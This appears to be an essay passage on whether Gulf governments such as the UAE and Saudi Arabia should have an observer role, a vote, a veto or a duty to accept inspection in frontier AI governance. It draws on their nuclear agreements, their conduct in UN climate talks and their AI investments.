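Democracies also spy on their citizens. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that the campaign group Freedom House still rates the United States "free" online, but its score has fallen substantially, partly because federal authorities monitor activists on a large scale. This is a good reason to apply any rule on surveillance to everyone. But the two cases are not equal, because American voters can remove their government and Emirati residents cannot.

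### Should democracies set the terms?

According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei argued before he sought Gulf investment that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The first reason applies far more to China than to Qatar. The second assumes that democracies would use their position to protect people in the Gulf. But the publicly known American conditions on chips for G42 and HUMAIN deal mainly with security and Chinese access, and apparently do not limit how Emirati or Saudi police use AI.

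Elected governments can also claim an authority that ruling families lack, since their citizens chose them, but American voters did not choose rules on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. Hendrix and Jahangir report that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates free online. Internet freedom is not the same as democracy, but a body open only to those countries would make rules for the other 91 per cent of users without asking their governments.

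China also poses a problem for Amodei's principle, because anyone who accepts China's participation in AI governance cannot reject the UAE merely for being an autocracy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and MIRI's draft treaty could not take effect without it. The nuclear treaty likewise treated the Soviet Union as a necessary party.

A defender of the principle could say that autocracies should take part only when an agreement would fail without them. This position is consistent, and it gives the Gulf states a smaller role than China because they control less. But it rewards a government for acquiring the means to wreck an agreement.

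Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, objected to building any such campus in the Gulf. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he expects the computing clusters built this decade to train AI that gives a decisive military advantage. He thinks that building them in Middle Eastern autocracies risks the theft of model weights and leaves vital national security assets at the mercy of dictators. He also thinks natural gas could power the clusters in the United States, so the Gulf's cheap energy does not persuade him. He concludes that the national interest requires building them in America.

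The division of control at Stargate UAE makes seizure less of a concern, because Abu Dhabi would struggle to run the cluster without OpenAI and Oracle. Theft of the model weights is harder to rule out, because they have to be on the site while the model runs there. The premise about AI's military importance is a forecast, and a stolen model would be worth less if several developers stay close to the leader.

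Aschenbrenner's argument is about where to build AI clusters, and the US government has since decided against him. With the cluster now under construction in the UAE, his worries are good reasons to want inspectors and strong security there, but both require the consent of the Emirati government, which he doesn't trust.

### Does paying for AI give a right to govern it?

A shareholder's rights over a company come from the contract under which it bought the shares. Rules for frontier AI would bind developers that MGX does not own and people who never sold it anything. A bank that lends to a drug company earns interest, but nobody thinks it should also vote on which drugs are safe, and if anything the loan is a reason to keep it out of that decision.

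Gulf states have gained a say in international institutions by providing money before. In 1981 Saudi Arabia agreed to lend the International Monetary Fund up to 8 billion special drawing rights, the Fund's unit of account, and its voting share roughly doubled. But the Fund lends its members' money to governments in trouble, so members who contribute more have more to lose from a bad decision. MGX invested in private companies in return for a share of their profits, and the UAE already has a large gain from those investments. The 1981 case would be a better precedent if a Gulf government paid for a public body that tests models, and even then the other members would have to stop that government from choosing the testers.

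Hosting AI data centres gives a government a stronger claim to help set the rules than investing in AI does, because inspections and shutdowns depend on its cooperation. Governments may also follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. But G42 removed Huawei equipment under American pressure even though the UAE had no vote on American export rules. That pressure worked because the US could withhold chips, and it would work less well if the US lost interest in the rule or the UAE found another supplier. A host government's consent to inspections is therefore worth having, but the government could give it in return for chips as easily as for a vote on the rules.

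### Exclusion, dependence and the people affected

Supporters of a Gulf role also warn that excluding these states would push them towards China. Gulf states are unlikely to give up American chips in response, but they would sacrifice much less by joining a Chinese-led institution, such as the proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation. However, membership in American-led groups has not ended the UAE's dealings with Chinese companies, so the argument may justify inviting Gulf states but not making large concessions to get them to accept.

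A more general argument is that people should have some say in decisions that could seriously harm them, and frontier AI could harm people everywhere. This applies equally to residents of Abu Dhabi and Nairobi, however much money or however many chips their countries have, so it is not a reason to give the UAE a larger role than Kenya.

The people of the Gulf also have a claim to a say in the rules, and their rulers represent some of them badly. Roughly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, who have no part in choosing its government and can rarely criticise it safely. Still, excluding the UAE's officials would leave those residents with no representation at all. Other governments could let independent Gulf researchers and exiled activists address the body too, though the Gulf governments would probably object.

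Faisal Al Bannai bases his case on dependence, and has called a country without control of a model a hostage to its supplier. According to Khaleej Times, he said countries that put someone else's model into a robot without understanding it may get the job done but cannot fully know the model's limits or dangerous edge cases. A supplier could also change a hospital's model overnight, or withdraw it on Washington's orders.

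This is a good argument for letting customers test a model and for giving them notice before a supplier cuts them off. A government can get both from a contract, without a vote on how OpenAI trains its next model in Texas. Taken further, the argument works against common rules, because if every government controlled the weights of a frontier model, no agreement could reliably restrict what the model does.

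### The nuclear record

The UAE has already accepted strict limits on a dangerous technology. Under its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium, and it adopted the IAEA's additional protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. Both processes can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors need less than 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. The additional protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to sites the government has not declared.

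American officials call this combination the "gold standard". The UAE has since become the only Arab country to build commercial nuclear plants, as NucNet notes, and it has kept its promise.

Saudi Arabia also wants American reactors but has refused these terms. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988 and has had a basic inspection agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. In 2024 it gave up an exemption that had suspended most of the usual inspection procedures, which was a real step towards openness. It has still not adopted the additional protocol, which was in place in 144 countries in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association.

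Holding out seems to have worked for Saudi Arabia. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that the agreement it signed with the US in July 2026 supports Saudi plans for enrichment, subject to a two-year study of whether enrichment makes commercial sense. Enrichment could start below 5 per cent and reach 20 per cent with further approval, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Getting to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Exchange Monitor that it was "just not true" that the deal grants enrichment. He is right that approval is not automatic, but the UAE's agreement ruled out enrichment altogether.

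In place of the additional protocol, Saudi Arabia will give the IAEA faster access to sites that the deal covers. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says this does not extend to undeclared sites, where a secret programme would be. The crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, and Cato cites an American intelligence assessment from September 2026 that Riyadh has not ruled them out. As of early December, the deal was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted against it (The Times of Israel, *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*). President Trump says it also depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that the text contains no such condition.

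The UAE's 2009 promise not to enrich uranium is weak evidence that it keeps its word while Saudi Arabia bargains, because the UAE gave up little. It had no enrichment plant to close and could buy fuel from several countries. A side document to the agreement also lets it ask for new talks if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country better terms. The Saudi deal may give it grounds to do so, and its response will be better evidence of its reliability than the original promise was.

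The nearest equivalent in AI would be a Gulf state renouncing large training runs and using foreign models instead. The comparison breaks down in several places:

- An enrichment plant is separate from the reactor it supplies. A single AI data centre can answer customers' questions on Monday and begin a banned training run on Tuesday.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect traces of it months later. A copied file of model weights leaves the original untouched and may leave no trace outside the computer's own logs.
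- A country can store years of reactor fuel. A supplier can cut off access to an AI model in seconds, so Al Bannai's worry about dependence is much more serious here than it would have been in 2009.
- The IAEA and its inspection methods existed decades before the UAE signed. No AI agency exists whose methods Abu Dhabi could simply accept.

Davenport describes one arrangement that does resemble Stargate UAE. The United States could build and run a uranium enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia and keep Saudi staff away from the technology. She doubts that Washington could stop knowledge from leaking or protect the plant in a war. Both doubts also apply to an American computing cluster in Abu Dhabi.

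### Conduct in UN climate talks

In the climate talks, no single partner can withhold something a Gulf state wants, and nearly 200 countries normally decide by consensus. At the 2023 talks in Dubai, with an Emirati presiding, they all agreed to a text on "transitioning away from fossil fuels". According to Inside Story, Saudi Arabia and Russia have since kept that phrase out of every international forum.

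More than 80 countries wanted a plan for that transition at COP30, the 2025 talks in Brazil, but did not get one. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia’s Role in Obstructing the Energy Transition at COP30* (2026), by a human rights group critical of Gulf governments, accuses a Saudi-led coalition of using the consensus rule to block provisions, delaying discussions and holding closed meetings. The number of countries in that coalition is uncertain. An informal list of opponents included the group of least developed countries, but the group's lead adviser told Carbon Brief that this was "not correct".

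At COP31 in Turkey in November 2026, Saudi Arabia did not formally block the main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to cutting fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out when many developing countries would have accepted the text. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said that oil states had "hijacked" the summit, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The dispute is partly about whether to look at the drafting or the final decision. Under a consensus rule, a country can keep wording out of a draft by making clear that it would never accept it, leaving countries that want the wording to block the text openly.

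Saudi Arabia's negotiator, Mohammad Ayoub, said that countries should choose climate solutions to suit their circumstances. He also argued that the 22 Arab states account for less than 2 per cent of historical emissions, according to Eleftheria Online's *COP31*. That is a fair point about who caused climate change. The attempt by Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya to delay the next major reports from the UN's climate science panel is harder to defend. Governments approve the summaries of those reports line by line, and the attempt is a good reason not to give them similar control over the International AI Safety Report.

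The UAE told COP31 that it was committed to implementing the 2023 agreement in full, according to WAM's *UAE reaffirms COP31 priorities on implementing UAE Consensus* (2026). WAM is the UAE's state news agency and was reporting the government's own promises, so this is weak evidence of what the UAE did in the negotiations. Ayoub spoke for the Arab Group, which includes the UAE. The UAE may have wanted stronger language and lost the argument within the group, or it may have been content to let Saudi Arabia take the blame.

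Saudi Arabia would probably be less obstructive on AI than it has been in climate talks. Oil pays for much of the Saudi state, while HUMAIN still needs far more money than it earns. Saudi Arabia therefore has less to lose from a cap on training than from a cut in oil use, at least until its data centres are built and rented out. An AI agreement could also start with the few countries that have large clusters, whereas climate policy needs nearly every country to cut emissions. But requiring consensus would be a danger in AI talks too. Members of the climate convention never adopted a general voting rule, partly because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting in the 1990s. At COP31, members again failed to agree on how to reform their decision-making.

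### Which role do the arguments support?

| Role | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | People affected by AI have a claim; exclusion makes Chinese-led bodies more attractive | The invitation may improve the image of a repressive government |
| Vote | The same claim, if every state gets a vote; the practical value of a host's consent | Repression, when the rules concern how governments use AI |
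| Veto | A host's consent, but only over entry to its own territory | Saudi conduct in climate talks; the claims of everyone else affected |
| Duty to accept inspection | The dangers of theft, seizure and hidden training runs | The host's wish to protect its own and its tenants' secrets |

Owning shares in a developer does not justify giving a Gulf government any of these roles. The case for inspection is the strongest, and it holds whether or not one trusts Gulf governments. Anyone who thinks the UAE is reliable should expect it to agree to inspections, and the fear that it will steal a model is even more reason to want inspectors there.

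The case for giving Gulf governments a vote depends on what the body decides. It is stronger if the body sets limits on training runs, because Gulf governments know things about large data centres that most others don't, and the limits would hardly affect their police. Their votes could do real damage if the body decides which kinds of surveillance are acceptable. One body could handle both subjects with different members voting on each, although governments would then argue about which subject a proposal belonged to.

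The Gulf states' influence would also depend on the majority needed to approve a proposal. In a council of 15 that requires two-thirds, six members can block a proposal. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would need four allies to do so. If all six Gulf states had seats, they could block proposals by themselves, so a council that small should not seat them all.

Drafters could also give a vote only to states that accept inspection of undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Judging by its nuclear record, the UAE might well agree, provided its neighbours faced the same condition. Saudi Arabia would probably ask for an exception, as it did with the additional protocol. If it got one, the UAE could reasonably ask for the same.
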